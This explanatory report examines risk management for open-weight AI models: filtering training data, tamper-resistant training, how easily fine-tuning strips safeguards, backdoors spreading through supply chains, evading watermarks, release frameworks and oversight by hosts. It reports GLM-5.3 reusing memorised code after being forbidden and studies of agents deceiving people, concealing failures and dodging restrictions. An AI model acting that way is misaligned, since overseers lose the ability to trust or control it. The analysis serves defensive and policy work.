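Closed developers can solve part of the problem by giving vetted defenders wider access to their models' cyber abilities. OpenAI has a programme that does this, and it added Hugging Face after the incident. Joining earlier would have helped Hugging Face with the blocked requests, but it would not have kept the stolen credentials inside the company. Many small organisations also won't apply until after an attack. But an open-weight model that reads attack code for any defender will also write it for an attacker, and the developer can't offer the first use without allowing the second.

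### Can defenders adapt as fast as attackers?

In OpenAI's statement on the incident, Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere", and argued that no company would solve AI safety by working in secret. According to The Next Web, he also argued that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Defence does have this advantage, because when someone finds and fixes a flaw in widely used software, every user who installs the update benefits. Cisco has released open-weight models that search code for such flaws, so even a small software company can look for them. Defenders also know their own systems better than attackers do and can watch what happens inside them.

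Henry Papadatos of SaferAI called Delangue's argument overstated. He said developers shouldn't publish models with dangerous abilities, because hospitals can't adapt as quickly as a ransomware gang, which can change tactics in a week.

The disagreement is mostly about how quickly fixes reach the people who need them. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes in Firefox's code but had not yet sent them to users. A published fix shows attackers where the flaw is, and for six releases the model could exploit it before the update arrived. Browsers update themselves quickly, but a hospital may have to wait for a scanner's maker to approve an update, then find a night when the scanner isn't needed.

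Better access to AI does little to shorten that delay. Most of the NCSC's advice in November was ordinary security work, such as finding out which systems face the internet and closing off those that don't need to. It said these measures would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen. The attacks are also noisy, so organisations that keep good logs can detect them more easily, although future tools may be quieter. If a hospital hasn't done this work because it is short of staff, downloading GLM-5.2 won't fix the shortage.

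Attackers also have more freedom to let an agent act alone. A criminal whose agent makes a mistake loses an attempt, but patients may suffer if a hospital's agent wrongly disconnects a server. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* argues more generally that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers. David Chismon, one of the agency's technical chiefs, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term, because autonomous defences aren't yet mature enough to rely on.

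The balance may shift over a longer period. Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency, compares the coming years to a forest fire that does widespread damage but also clears away the brush. Old, insecure systems will either get fixed or get attacked until someone replaces them. That would eventually support Delangue's view, but the owners of those systems would suffer considerable harm in the meantime.

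For now, Papadatos is probably right about hospitals and Delangue about companies like Hugging Face, which had engineers, processors and good monitoring before the attack. AISI's lag of 4 to 7 months gives defenders with access to the best closed models time to find and fix weaknesses before attackers can download something similar, but it doesn't help an organisation that installs updates once a year. The insurer could use that time well if it has a security team. The small model it uses to sort claims couldn't help it read thousands of lines of attack logs, so it should arrange vetted access to a closed model now, or test a large open-weight one on rented hardware that it controls.

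## What can a developer do to reduce the risk before releasing weights?

A developer's most durable option is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, because a user who wants the model to have that knowledge must then train the model on it. Training a model to resist tampering has been much less successful. A careful developer therefore also tries to find out how dangerous other people could make the model, and uses the answer to decide whether to release the weights. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August 2026 for safety tests, but the model card doesn't include the results.

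### What still works after a download

OpenAI went back to the previous version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that an April 2025 update flattered users too much and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were soon downloading more than 3 million times a month.

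A protection therefore still works after release only if it is part of the weights or affected how the developer made them. Z.ai said it screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained the model to reject malicious tasks, according to Baptista and Chen's Reuters report on the launch of GLM-5.3. Of these three protections, only the training carries over to downloaded copies of the model.

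Even that training offers little assurance. CAISI warns that people who host the model themselves can get around it, however well the model resists jailbreaks. Casper and colleagues refer to thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable the safeguards.

Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems in making open-weight models safer. The problems concern the choice of training data, training methods that make models resist tampering, tests of what a model can do after tampering, staged release, and ways to trace models once they have spread. The 22 researchers come from universities, the UK's AI Security Institute, Hugging Face and elsewhere. They say a user can undo any safeguard with enough data and training, so the practical aim is to make this difficult enough to deter most people.

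### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Filtering means removing documents on a dangerous subject before pre-training, the stage at which a model picks up most of its knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested it by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data from which they had removed material relevant to biological weapons. They first flagged documents containing suspicious terms, then ran a classifier on only those. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation needed to train the model.

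Even an accurate filter throws away a lot of harmless text. In an invented example, one document in 10,000 is dangerous, and a classifier catches 99 per cent of the dangerous ones but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. Out of a million documents, it would remove 99 of the 100 dangerous ones and 9,999 harmless ones. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the *Deep Ignorance* filter also discarded many harmless documents.

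The filtered models knew much less about the removed subject but did as well as unfiltered models on unrelated tasks. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach them the missing material by training them for up to 10,000 more steps on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The models substantially resisted relearning it, and did so for more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training.

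Three hundred million tokens is about as much text as 2,000 long books, which is more than most people could collect on such a subject. The attack needed little computation, however. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, or roughly 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations in total (6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million), which is less than a day's work for one modern AI processor. The result is good evidence about people with modest resources but little evidence about a government laboratory with its own data. Five of the study's ten authors also helped write the list of 16 problems, which describes filtering favorably, but a separate group at Anthropic also found that filtering reduced a model's knowledge of biological risks.

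O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information missing from their training data when it appeared in the prompt. A search tool can put it there, and most agents have one. For a model connected to the web, filtering therefore helps mainly when the information is hard to find or the user doesn't know what to look for.

Filtering the pre-training text also works poorly for hacking, because attackers and defenders need the same knowledge. A model that had never seen attack code could not have helped Hugging Face read its logs in July. Filtering also can't stop a model from gaining hacking skills through later practice. Z.ai had GLM-5.3 practise finding software flaws, and the model also became much better at exploiting them, which happened "faster than we expected", according to Z.ai's model card.

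The results of filtering training data vary by subject and method. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works better for whole fields of science or engineering than for very narrow topics or for tendencies such as toxicity. OpenAI's researchers found that the filtering used for gpt-oss had been ineffective, but developers rarely publish how much text they removed, so outsiders can't easily tell what went wrong. Nobody knows yet whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need stricter filters. A filter also has to work in every language on the internet, and a developer may not discover that it failed until the end of a long and expensive training run.

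Some researchers train a model so that selected abilities sit in separate parts of the network. The developer can then keep the full model and publish a version without those parts. Tse and colleagues say this has worked only at small scale. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* announces research on whether dangerous abilities can be separated from general intelligence at all. If they can, a company like the insurer would lose nothing by using the reduced version, since handling claims doesn't require knowledge of virology.

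### Training a model to resist tampering

A developer whose model has already learned something dangerous can try to make it hard for others to bring out. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) developed one approach in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. During training, the developer repeatedly copies the model, attacks the copy, measures how harmful it has become, and adjusts the original so that the same attack would achieve less. In simplified form, the training looks for weights θ that make this sum as small as possible:

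L_useful(θ) + λ × L_harm(A(θ))

A(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack. L_useful measures how badly the original model does ordinary work, L_harm measures how capable the attacked copy is of harm, and λ sets how much the developer prioritizes reducing L_harm over reducing L_useful. If λ is too high, the model becomes safe because it can no longer do useful work.

A developer can train a model to resist attacks, but only those it has thought of, so the finished model may remain open to others. If the developer then tests the model with similar attacks, the safeguard will look stronger than it is. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-tested published defences and found that small changes to the set-up could make one that had looked durable fail. They advise developers to claim protection only against the specific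 threats they have tested.

An attacker who has the weights can also keep trying in private. If each attempt had only a 5 per cent chance of success and the attempts were independent, at least one of 50 attempts would succeed about 92 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). A developer that had kept the weights closed might notice the first few attempts and ban the account.

Unlearning, which means training a model to forget a subject, has had similar trouble. According to Tse and colleagues, it tends to hide knowledge rather than delete it, and researchers have recovered the knowledge with very little further training. Filtering probably does so much better because it leaves nothing to recover. Researchers have also proposed encrypting the weights so that a model runs only with an authorised key, but nobody has demonstrated this on a leading model. It would also let the key holder shut the model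 off, which many companies choose open weights to avoid.

### Finding out how bad it could get

A developer needs to test what the model can do without its safeguards, since they may not survive release. Ordinary safety tests can't show this, because a model that refuses a request may still be able to carry it out. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) found that removing safeguards increases dangerous ability more in larger models, so tests of refusals are most misleading for the largest ones.

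Before it published gpt-oss, OpenAI took the more direct approach of training the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). The biology training used relevant tasks and gave the model access to a web browser, while the hacking training used puzzles from security competitions. OpenAI then compared the altered model with other open-weight models and with o3, one of its closed models, which it rated below its "High" danger level in both fields.

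The altered model did worse than o3. Compared with other open-weight models, it raised the level of biological ability at most slightly. OpenAI says these results contributed to its decision to publish.

This is a much better test than asking the released model dangerous questions, but OpenAI chose the tests and the comparison, and it wanted to release the model. The result is also only an estimate of the model's maximum capability, since a more skilful team, or the same team a year later, might have got more out of the same weights.

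GLM-5.3 shows how far off such an estimate could be. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 in June, and within about two months further training had raised the ExploitBench score from 24.4 to 54.4 per cent. Anyone with Z.ai's staff, practice tasks and processors could presumably have done something similar with the June download. Few attackers have those resources, but some governments do. A worst-case test of GLM-5.2 should have predicted the increase, yet even Z.ai was surprised by how quickly the ability grew.

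Test scores can also overstate a model's ability. Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source code, then reviewed the runs in which it succeeded. In about 80 per cent of those runs, the model had made some use of code memorised in training, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Its success rate may therefore overstate how well it would do on a company's private software. A developer deciding whether to release weights needs tests built on code that no model has been trained on, as well as a serious attempt to train the model for harm.

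Developers also have to repeat the tests. Tse and colleagues recommend doing so after any material change to the model's training data, later training, tools or release method. A developer that relied on GLM-5.2's results because the underlying network was the same would have missed the whole increase.

### Deciding whether to publish

Tse and colleagues' framework, published in November 2026, is meant to turn such results into a decision. Five of the eight contributors work at Concordia AI and three at Z.ai, which makes money from the popularity of its open-weight models and would have to apply the rules to itself. The framework covers only open-weight models close to the best available. It asks developers to consider four dimensions together:

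- Deployment environment is where and how people will use the model, and what oversight they will have. A developer can limit this for a closed model but not for a download that might end up in a hospital or on a criminal's server.
- Threat source is who or what could cause harm, including accidents and faults in the model. For deliberate misuse, the framework distinguishes ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and groups with resources like the developer's own.
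- Enabling capability is what the model makes possible. For an open-weight model, this means the most that a well-resourced group could get out of the weights, not what the model does as released.
- Societal resilience is how well a society can withstand the harm and recover from it, for example through better computer security or checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

A release becomes unacceptable when the first three together exceed what society can absorb. The framework offers no formula for this and recommends an overall judgement. Because resilience varies, the same model could be acceptable in one year and not in another, or safe enough for a country whose hospitals update their systems promptly but too dangerous for one whose hospitals don't. However, weights go to every country at once, and the framework doesn't specify whose resilience should count.

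Tse and colleagues also argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of measured ability than a closed one. If two models get the same score on a hacking test, system-level safeguards prevent some of the harm from the closed model, but the open-weight model has no such protection and someone may improve it. The four kinds of user also help each other, since a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users who couldn't do it themselves.

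The argument is sound if the closed model's protections work. If criminals can buy resold access or get past the filters, the difference in risk between the two models is smaller than the framework implies, and Tse and colleagues concede that closed developers' controls sometimes fail. They also suggest that thresholds for open models could rise if outside researchers get better at finding problems. But they don't say how much lower the thresholds should start, so a developer could accept the principle and still release nearly any model.

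The result of the assessment is one of three zones.

| Zone | When it applies | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even from versions that others have stripped or retrained for harm | Publishes the weights with documentation, and watches for problems |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with extra protections | Releases in stages, or limits access to vetted researchers, approved users or an API |
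| Red | The model crosses a line set for a particular danger, such as biological weapons | Suspends the release and reassesses the model |

The yellow zone is the hardest to apply. Access limits can make a risk tolerable while they last, but a staged release usually ends with the weights being public, which removes the limits. The model should therefore have to qualify as green before the last stage, and the framework would be stricter if it made this requirement explicit. If a model turns out to be red after publication, the framework can only call for hosting platforms and others to respond.

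The framework also bases the amount of testing on how a model compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them needs the most intensive tests and an outside audit, while one well below them needs much less testing. GLM-5.3 would be hard to place because, in Z.ai's own tests, it scored slightly higher than Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 at finding flaws but far lower at turning them into attacks.

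The framework's discussion of risks leaves out loss of control, in which a model acts against the wishes of the people running it and they cannot stop it. Tse and colleagues say there is no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes this worse, though the red lines they borrow from an earlier framework do cover it. Recent incidents give their view some support. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July ran on closed models, and The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* cites a Reuters finding that no agent powered by a Chinese model was known to have escaped its operators' control.

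But Reuters also found at least 20 studies in which such agents deceived people, concealed failures or tried to get around restrictions. GLM-5.3 itself kept reproducing code from memory after Irregular had explicitly forbidden it. Even if publishing weights doesn't make a loss of control more likely, it makes one harder to end, because the developer can't shut down other people's copies. That seems a good enough reason to consider loss of control when deciding whether to release weights, since nobody can reverse the release.

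### Two weeks in August

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would publish the weights in about two weeks, after finishing its security assessments and strengthening the safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that selected security partners first got access in controlled environments. Z.ai then opened API access, and it published the weights on 28 August. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that this was, to Wagner's knowledge, the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying open weights.

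Tse and colleagues write that Z.ai finished its safety evaluations before releasing the weights. They base this on a statement that Z.ai posted on 14 August, two weeks before the release. The statement is evidence of what Z.ai planned, but not of what the tests found. The day after the release, the German trade site KIberblick concluded that outsiders could not judge what the delay had achieved.

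Two weeks was too short to remove dangerous knowledge by filtering, which would have required a new pre-training run lasting weeks or months. The network underneath GLM-5.3 had been public since June anyway. Two weeks was probably also too short for a thorough worst-case test, unless Z.ai had started earlier. Harvey needed two months to retrain Kimi K3 for legal work, and training a model for harm is similar work.

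Z.ai could have used the time to strengthen the model's refusals, but later tests provide little evidence that this worked. Irregular tested the published weights in October on 13 simulated attacks, and the model refused none. Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, reported in September that fairly simple techniques could bypass the safeguards. Neither company compared the model with an earlier version, so the extra training may still have helped somewhat. Z.ai also meant the safeguards to allow authorised security testing, which can look just like an attack. Even much stronger refusals would have protected only against people who did not modify the weights.

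Z.ai had planned to reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users under a "trusted access" programme. Such a restriction can work on Z.ai's own service, but according to Axios, the company acknowledged that it would have no control over how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

The two-week wait was more useful for warning defenders. On the day of the announcement, Z.ai said its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high severity, including some in the Linux kernel and other widely used software. It also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. A maintainer can confirm a flaw and write a fix in two weeks, but many organisations will take longer to install it. The US government estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the leading American systems, so defenders with access to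 those systems had already had about four months to prepare, and the wait extended that by roughly an eighth.

Restricting a model to vetted partners also has a downside, because small software projects can't use it to check their own code. Z.ai argued that such projects should have the same tools as large companies, and KIberblick gives the example of a maintainer whose commercial model refused to analyse a flaw in the maintainer's own software. KIberblick also doubts that releasing GLM-5.3 helped attackers much, because even the most compressed version needs 217 GB of memory, and someone who can afford that could also have paid for a closed model. Attackers can rent the hardware by the hour, though, which weakens the point about cost. As KIberblick recognises, they also gain a model that no provider can block.

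A developer's strongest option during a delay is not to release the weights. Z.ai kept that option open for two weeks, but it had announced an approximate release date before the assessments were finished, so it presumably expected the model to pass. A delay would be more convincing if the developer said beforehand which results would stop the release, let outsiders try to train the model for harm, and published their findings. Because Z.ai waited, customers and officials can more easily ask it and its competitors to delay future releases.

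## Who oversees an open-weight model once companies have downloaded it?

The company that runs an open-weight model, or its hosting provider, does most of the oversight. The developer of a closed model can watch for abuse, ban accounts, fix faults and withdraw a bad version for every customer at once. After a developer publishes weights, other organisations can do parts of this work for the users they can see, but nobody does it for a person who runs a copy in private. Many companies also don't know which base model is inside a product they use, so they may miss a warning that applies to them.

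### Where each duty goes

When OpenAI withdrew its faulty GPT-4o update in April 2025, its customers didn't have to do anything. If gpt-oss-120b had the same fault, every hosting provider and every company with its own copy would have to hear about it and install a corrected version.

| Duty | Closed model | Open-weight model at a host | Self-hosted by a company | Run privately by a criminal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
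| Watching for abuse | Developer | Host and company | Company, if it keeps logs | Nobody |
| Banning users | Developer | Host | Company, for its own users | Nobody |
| Fixing faults | Developer | Developer may publish a fix, host installs it | Developer may publish a fix, company installs it | Nobody |
| Going back to an older version | Developer | Host, or company by moving elsewhere | Company, if it kept the files | Nobody |
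| Reporting incidents | Developer | Host and company | Company | Nobody |

A model-sharing site that only distributes the files can delete a model's page or ban its uploader, but it can't see what people do with files they have already downloaded.

A company that hosts its own model can more easily go back to an older version. If an update makes the insurer's model sort claims badly, the insurer can restore the old version that afternoon without asking anyone. Installing a fix can be harder, because the insurer trained its LoRA adapter for the old weights and would probably have to train and test a new one on the corrected base model.

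Monitoring suffers most when many companies each run their own copy of a model, because each company sees only a small share of the answers. Suppose a fault appears in one of every 100,000 answers. At 3,000 claims a day, the insurer would see it about once a month and might take it for a fluke. A developer answering ten million requests a day would see it 100 times a day.

The developer of an open-weight model can still learn indirectly about some kinds of misuse. Tse and colleagues suggest that it study abuse of similar closed models, test the modified versions that people post publicly, and exchange warnings with others. These methods can reveal a type of misuse but not who is behind it. Tse and colleagues also consider it unsettled who is responsible when someone modifies a released model to do harm.

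### How a flaw travels from a base model to a product

The insurer might buy claims software from a small company that fine-tuned a national AI project's model, which was itself built on a Chinese base model. Casper and colleagues warn that such long supply chains make it easier for one participant to introduce harmful behaviour and harder to establish who was at fault.

The most worrying case is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A model with a backdoor could sort claims correctly for years, then send any claim containing a certain odd phrase to the "pay at once" queue. The insurer's tests on old claims would not find this, because none of those claims contains the phrase.

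Ordinary flaws spread in the same way, which weakens the common precaution of checking work with products from two suppliers. Suppose the insurer runs each of its 3,000 daily claims through both products, and each is wrong 2 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about one claim a day (0.04 per cent). If both are built on the same base model and all their errors come from it, both will be wrong on the same 60 claims a day.

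Such overlap is common even among models that governments promote as national achievements. Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, and a state-funded model from the Japanese laboratory Abeja both use Alibaba's Qwen, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. Huxiu, a Chinese business site, reports in *中国开源大模型成全球AI底座，多国‘套壳’现象凸显* (2026) that at least three of the five finalists in South Korea's national AI project used Chinese models.

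A company that knows about a flaw in a model it has downloaded can sometimes correct it. The Japanese company Sakana AI built one version of its chatbot on DeepSeek V3.1, which refused to answer 72 per cent of politically sensitive questions. Lautier reports in *Le Japon lance Sakana Chat, son propre concurrent à ChatGPT* that after further training by Sakana, the refusal rate was close to zero and scores on standard benchmarks held up. These are presumably Sakana's own measurements. Refusals are easy to notice, so this success offers little reassurance about backdoors.

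### Rakuten AI 3.0 and the missing name

On 17 March 2026 the Japanese internet company Rakuten released Rakuten AI 3.0, which it called Japan's largest high-performance AI model. A government programme, GENIAC, paid part of the training cost. In its announcement, Rakuten (2026) said it had combined "the best from the open source community" with its own data, engineering and research, but did not mention DeepSeek.

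Users found the connection within hours. According to World Journal's *日最強「國產大模型」被扒全是中國代碼 中網民酸：又贏麻了*, which relays a Chinese outlet, the first clue came when users asked the model about islands that both Japan and China claim, and it gave China's position as well as Japan's. Although this wasn't an error, it made some users wonder who had trained the model. They then looked at its configuration file, which lists the settings that software needs to run the weights, and found the model type listed as DeepSeek V3.

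The configuration file alone doesn't quite prove where the model came from, because a company can train new weights from scratch using someone else's design. But the MIT licence lets anyone modify and sell DeepSeek's work only if they keep its copyright notice, and Rakuten left the notice out, then added a file containing it after users complained. This, together with the announcement's vague credit to the open-source community, leaves little doubt about the model's origin.

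Rakuten had no legal duty to advertise DeepSeek's name, and building on other people's models is normal. But the omission matters because a company using Rakuten AI 3.0 could read a warning about DeepSeek V3 and not realise that it was affected. The model card, the page of documentation published with the weights, gives the number of parameters (671 billion, the same as DeepSeek V3) but does not name a base model. Another account has since posted a copy of Rakuten's model with the same card. The practical harm was probably small, as Hugging Face at one point showed only 81 downloads of the original in a month.

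Something similar happened in September, when the Saudi state-backed company HUMAIN launched HUMAIN M3 as a "100% Saudi Model". Readers noticed that it had the same name and size as MiniMax M3, a Chinese model with 428 billion parameters that uses 23 billion at a time. The person who had announced HUMAIN M3 then confirmed that HUMAIN had built it on MiniMax's model, Huxiu reports. Outsiders could check both models because the details were public. They would have had much less information about a product available only through an API.

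### Can anyone trace a model after somebody has changed it?

A developer can hide a mark in the model's text. In one common method, the program that picks each token secretly divides the possible tokens into two equal groups, green and red, and favours the green ones. Someone with the key can count the green tokens in a passage. If g of its T tokens are green, the score is

z = (g − T/2) / √(T/4)

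A passage with 130 green tokens out of 200 has a z-score of about 4.2. Fewer than one in 50,000 unmarked passages would score that high. But the program that picks the tokens adds the watermark, so anyone who runs the model can switch it off. Researchers have therefore tried to build the watermark into the weights through training.

A fingerprint is a mark that identifies the model itself. For example, a developer can train the model to give a strange answer to a secret question, then put that question to a product it suspects of using the model. The developer can also add a faint pattern of noise to the weights and look for the pattern later.

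A statistical comparison of two models' weights can show whether one descends from the other, and it requires no preparation. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, while networks trained separately start from different random numbers and end up with unrelated weights. This test would be the obvious way to remove any remaining doubt about Rakuten AI 3.0, since both sets of weights are public.

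Finally, a developer can publish a signed record with the weights. It includes a hash, a short code calculated from the file that changes completely if even one number in the file changes. A matching hash shows that the insurer has exactly the file the developer released. The hash can't show which model a modified version came from, so everyone who modifies the model has to add a record of the version they started with.

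| Method | Works on a product behind an API? | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Text watermark added by the software | Yes | Switching it off |
| Text watermark trained into the weights | Yes | Often quantization, fine-tuning, merging or pruning |
| Secret question and answer | Yes | Deliberate removal, with some effort |
| Noise pattern in the weights | No | Distillation, or several kinds of change together |
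| Comparing weights | No | Merging several models, or distillation |
| Signed records | Only if the seller shares them | Leaving a step out |

Merging combines the weights of several models, for instance by averaging them, and pruning deletes the weights that matter least. Distillation is the hardest change to trace because it trains a separate network, which doesn't have to share any weights with the original. Researchers are working on tests that compare only the models' answers, which might help trace distilled models.

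Scale is another problem. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports more than 200,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face. Comparing each with just 100 well-known base models would take 20 million tests, and people may upload thousands of new models a day. More ambitious schemes would let a developer prove something about how it trained a model, such as that it left out certain data, without revealing other details of the training. Casper and colleagues say this takes too much computation to be practical for large models.

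Developers don't seem to use tracing methods much. Casper and colleagues found no mention of them in the technical reports for ten of the most popular open-weight models of 2025, though a developer could be using one without saying so. The methods can help an honest company find out which warnings apply to its software, but they will rarely catch someone determined to hide a model's origin. Even perfect tracing would identify only the model, so investigators who proved that a phishing email came from Kimi K3 would still not know who had been running the model.

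### What 500 model cards leave out

Honest developers could save others much of this investigation by documenting where their models came from. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined how well developers do this. The study checked the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026 for a model card, safety information, a licence and an acceptable use policy, which lists what users may not do with the model.

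Nearly all the models (498) had a card, 425 had an explicit licence, and 376 had safety information, but only 106 had a use policy. Chae and colleagues didn't count Alibaba's usage policy for Qwen because the models' cards and licences don't refer to it, so users are unlikely to see it. Counting the 96 Qwen models would raise the number with a use policy to 202, or 40 per cent of the models.

How much a model card covered depended mainly on who wrote it. Cards from Meta and Google contained more safety terms than those for Qwen, while a model's popularity explained less than 1 per cent of the variation. Companies evidently don't avoid poorly documented models, so developers have little commercial reason to write better cards.

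Searching for safety terms can't show whether the information is useful. Chae and colleagues complain that many cards give only general warnings and omit what the developer tested or when the safeguards failed. They also found that developers rarely explain in a standard way which other models' outputs they trained on. Rakuten's card, published two months after the survey, fits the pattern. It has a licence and a paragraph warning of "biased, inaccurate, or unsafe outputs", but a company couldn't use it to decide what to test.

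Chae and colleagues propose three layers of documents that would work together:

- A safety card would state which models the new one descends from, whose outputs helped to train it, and how it behaved when testers tried realistic misuse.
- A standard use policy would replace the different lists of banned uses that developers now write for themselves.
- A tailored licence, based on Apache 2.0, would make the use policy part of the legal terms. It would also cover training on the model's outputs, and the card would take the place of the usual copyright notice.

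One argument for a new licence for open-weight models is that the usual ones undermine use policies. Apache 2.0 grants broad rights without restricting what people use the software for, so a separate policy that bans some uses conflicts with it. American courts are also reluctant to enforce terms that a website merely links to. Even a better licence might be weak, since copyright normally requires a human author and may not cover weights that an algorithm produced.

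Enforcement is the main difficulty. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military researchers used Meta's models although the licence prohibited it. Chae and colleagues accept that lawsuits won't be enough and suggest other measures, such as requiring people to acknowledge the safety information before they download a model, or removing models repeatedly linked to misuse. Requiring acknowledgement might stop a careless user, but a criminal can accept the terms and download the model anyway.

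The safety card is the most useful of the three proposals, and it doesn't depend on courts. The licence looks less likely to succeed. A licence that restricts use can't count as open source under the Open Source Initiative's rules, and Google and Meta moved to plain Apache 2.0 in 2026, the opposite of what Chae and colleagues recommend.

Developers would still describe their own models, as Chae and colleagues acknowledge, and some would leave out embarrassing facts. But with a compulsory line for the base model, a developer that omitted it, as Rakuten did, would at least have to leave a visible blank or make a false statement. A model-sharing site could then compare the weights with those of the declared parent, a single test instead of millions. The site would still need other tests to find a parent the developer had not declared.

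### Can hosting providers do the watching?

Hosting providers are the best substitute for a closed developer's oversight. A host knows who pays for each account, handles every request and can cut a customer off. Amazon already scores requests and answers on Bedrock for harmful content. Many companies rent open-weight models from hosts. Airbnb, for example, says it uses a small number of Chinese-origin models and runs them only through approved American providers to keep its data separate and protected, according to a Reuters report in the Hindustan Times.

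This arrangement keeps Airbnb's data away from Alibaba, and the company hosting the model could notice abuse. But it doesn't change what Alibaba trained into the weights, so a backdoor would work just as well on an American server.

Criminals can avoid careful hosts by finding one that doesn't check, or by renting bare processors and installing the model themselves. A company that rents out processors normally sees how much they are used, but not the prompts. It could still check who the customer is, which would matter for models as large as Kimi K3, because most people would have to rent hardware to run one. None of these checks apply to a small model run on a laptop. Oversight by hosts therefore covers a good deal of ordinary business use but much less of the deliberate misuse that worries governments.

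Monitoring also reduces privacy, one of the reasons companies chose open-weight models. Suppose a host handles ten million requests a day, of which 100 are abusive. Its classifier catches 90 per cent of the abusive requests and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest. Staff would receive about 10,090 flagged requests a day, of which only 90 would be abusive. If they read them all, they would mostly be reading innocent customers' business, including some of the insurer's medical letters.

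A host can reduce this intrusion by looking for suspicious accounts before reading messages. At the same error rate, the insurer's 3,000 daily claims would set off about three false alarms. An account that sent 1,000 phishing requests would set off about 900 alarms. The host could keep only the scores and let staff read messages only when an account's pattern looks suspicious. This would miss a criminal who mixes a few harmful requests with many harmless ones or spreads them over many accounts.

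Together with an identity check when an account is opened, this seems a fair compromise for most business customers. Customers with confidential data could be exempted from human review if they showed the host that they monitored their own use, much as OpenAI approves some customers for zero data retention. A company that can't accept even automated scanning has a good reason to host the model itself. Pushing it back to a host would do little for public safety, because the concern isn't about known companies such as an insurer using a model for claims. But a company that hosts its own model also has to monitor how it is used, because nobody else will.

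### What a company that hosts its own model should do

Tse and colleagues argue that companies which adapt or use a released model need their own internal governance, because the developer's controls don't travel with the weights. They leave the details open. A reasonable minimum would be:

1. Put one named person in charge of the model, with the authority to switch it off at any hour.
2. Record exactly what is running, including the base model, the version and its hash, any adapter, the quantization and the licence. A company that buys a finished product should ask the seller for the same list.
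3. Give each user an individual account, remove access when people leave, and keep the model's server off the public internet unless customers need to reach it.
4. Log who used the model, when, and which version answered. The logs may hold the most sensitive text in the company, so few people should be able to read them, and they need a deletion date.
5. Follow security notices for the base model and for the software that runs it, set a deadline for acting on serious ones, and test the model again after every change.
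6. Keep the previous version, and practise going back to it. Staff should also know how to do the work without the model for a few days.
7. Report serious faults to the base model's developer, and tell the people who were harmed.

The last duty is harder than it sounds. Rakuten, for example, asks users to raise problems on its public Hugging Face page or through its website. A public page is a bad place to describe an attack that still works. Developers who publish weights should offer a private address for such reports and a list that companies can join to receive warnings. Until they do, a company can ask its supplier, before signing a contract, where to send reports and how it will hear about problems that others have reported.

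For the insurer's sorter, most of this takes a few days' work at first and then a few hours a month. The version record and the logs matter most, because without them the insurer could not work out which claims a faulty version had handled. If the insurer gives or sells its fine-tuned model to another company, it becomes a supplier itself. It should name the base model, pass on the original documentation, and say what it changed and tested. Before sharing the model, it should check whether anyone could recover policyholders' details from the weights, since it could not take the model back.

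## What can governments do, and what have they done so far?

Governments have the most control over an open-weight model before its developer publishes it. Afterwards, they can act through the companies that host the model and help likely victims defend themselves. Of the European Union, China and the US federal government, only the EU has binding rules aimed at the dangers of the strongest models, including open ones. The US review programme reportedly excludes open-weight models, and most other US measures are about competition with China. China's government promotes open release, though officials there have started writing rules for it.

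### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model. The provider is the company that develops the model, or has somebody else develop it, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. A company can be a provider even if it is outside the EU or gives its model away. The European Commission, the EU's executive, explains how it interprets these rules in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). It generally treats a language model as general-purpose if training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations, which is typical of a model with about one billion parameters.

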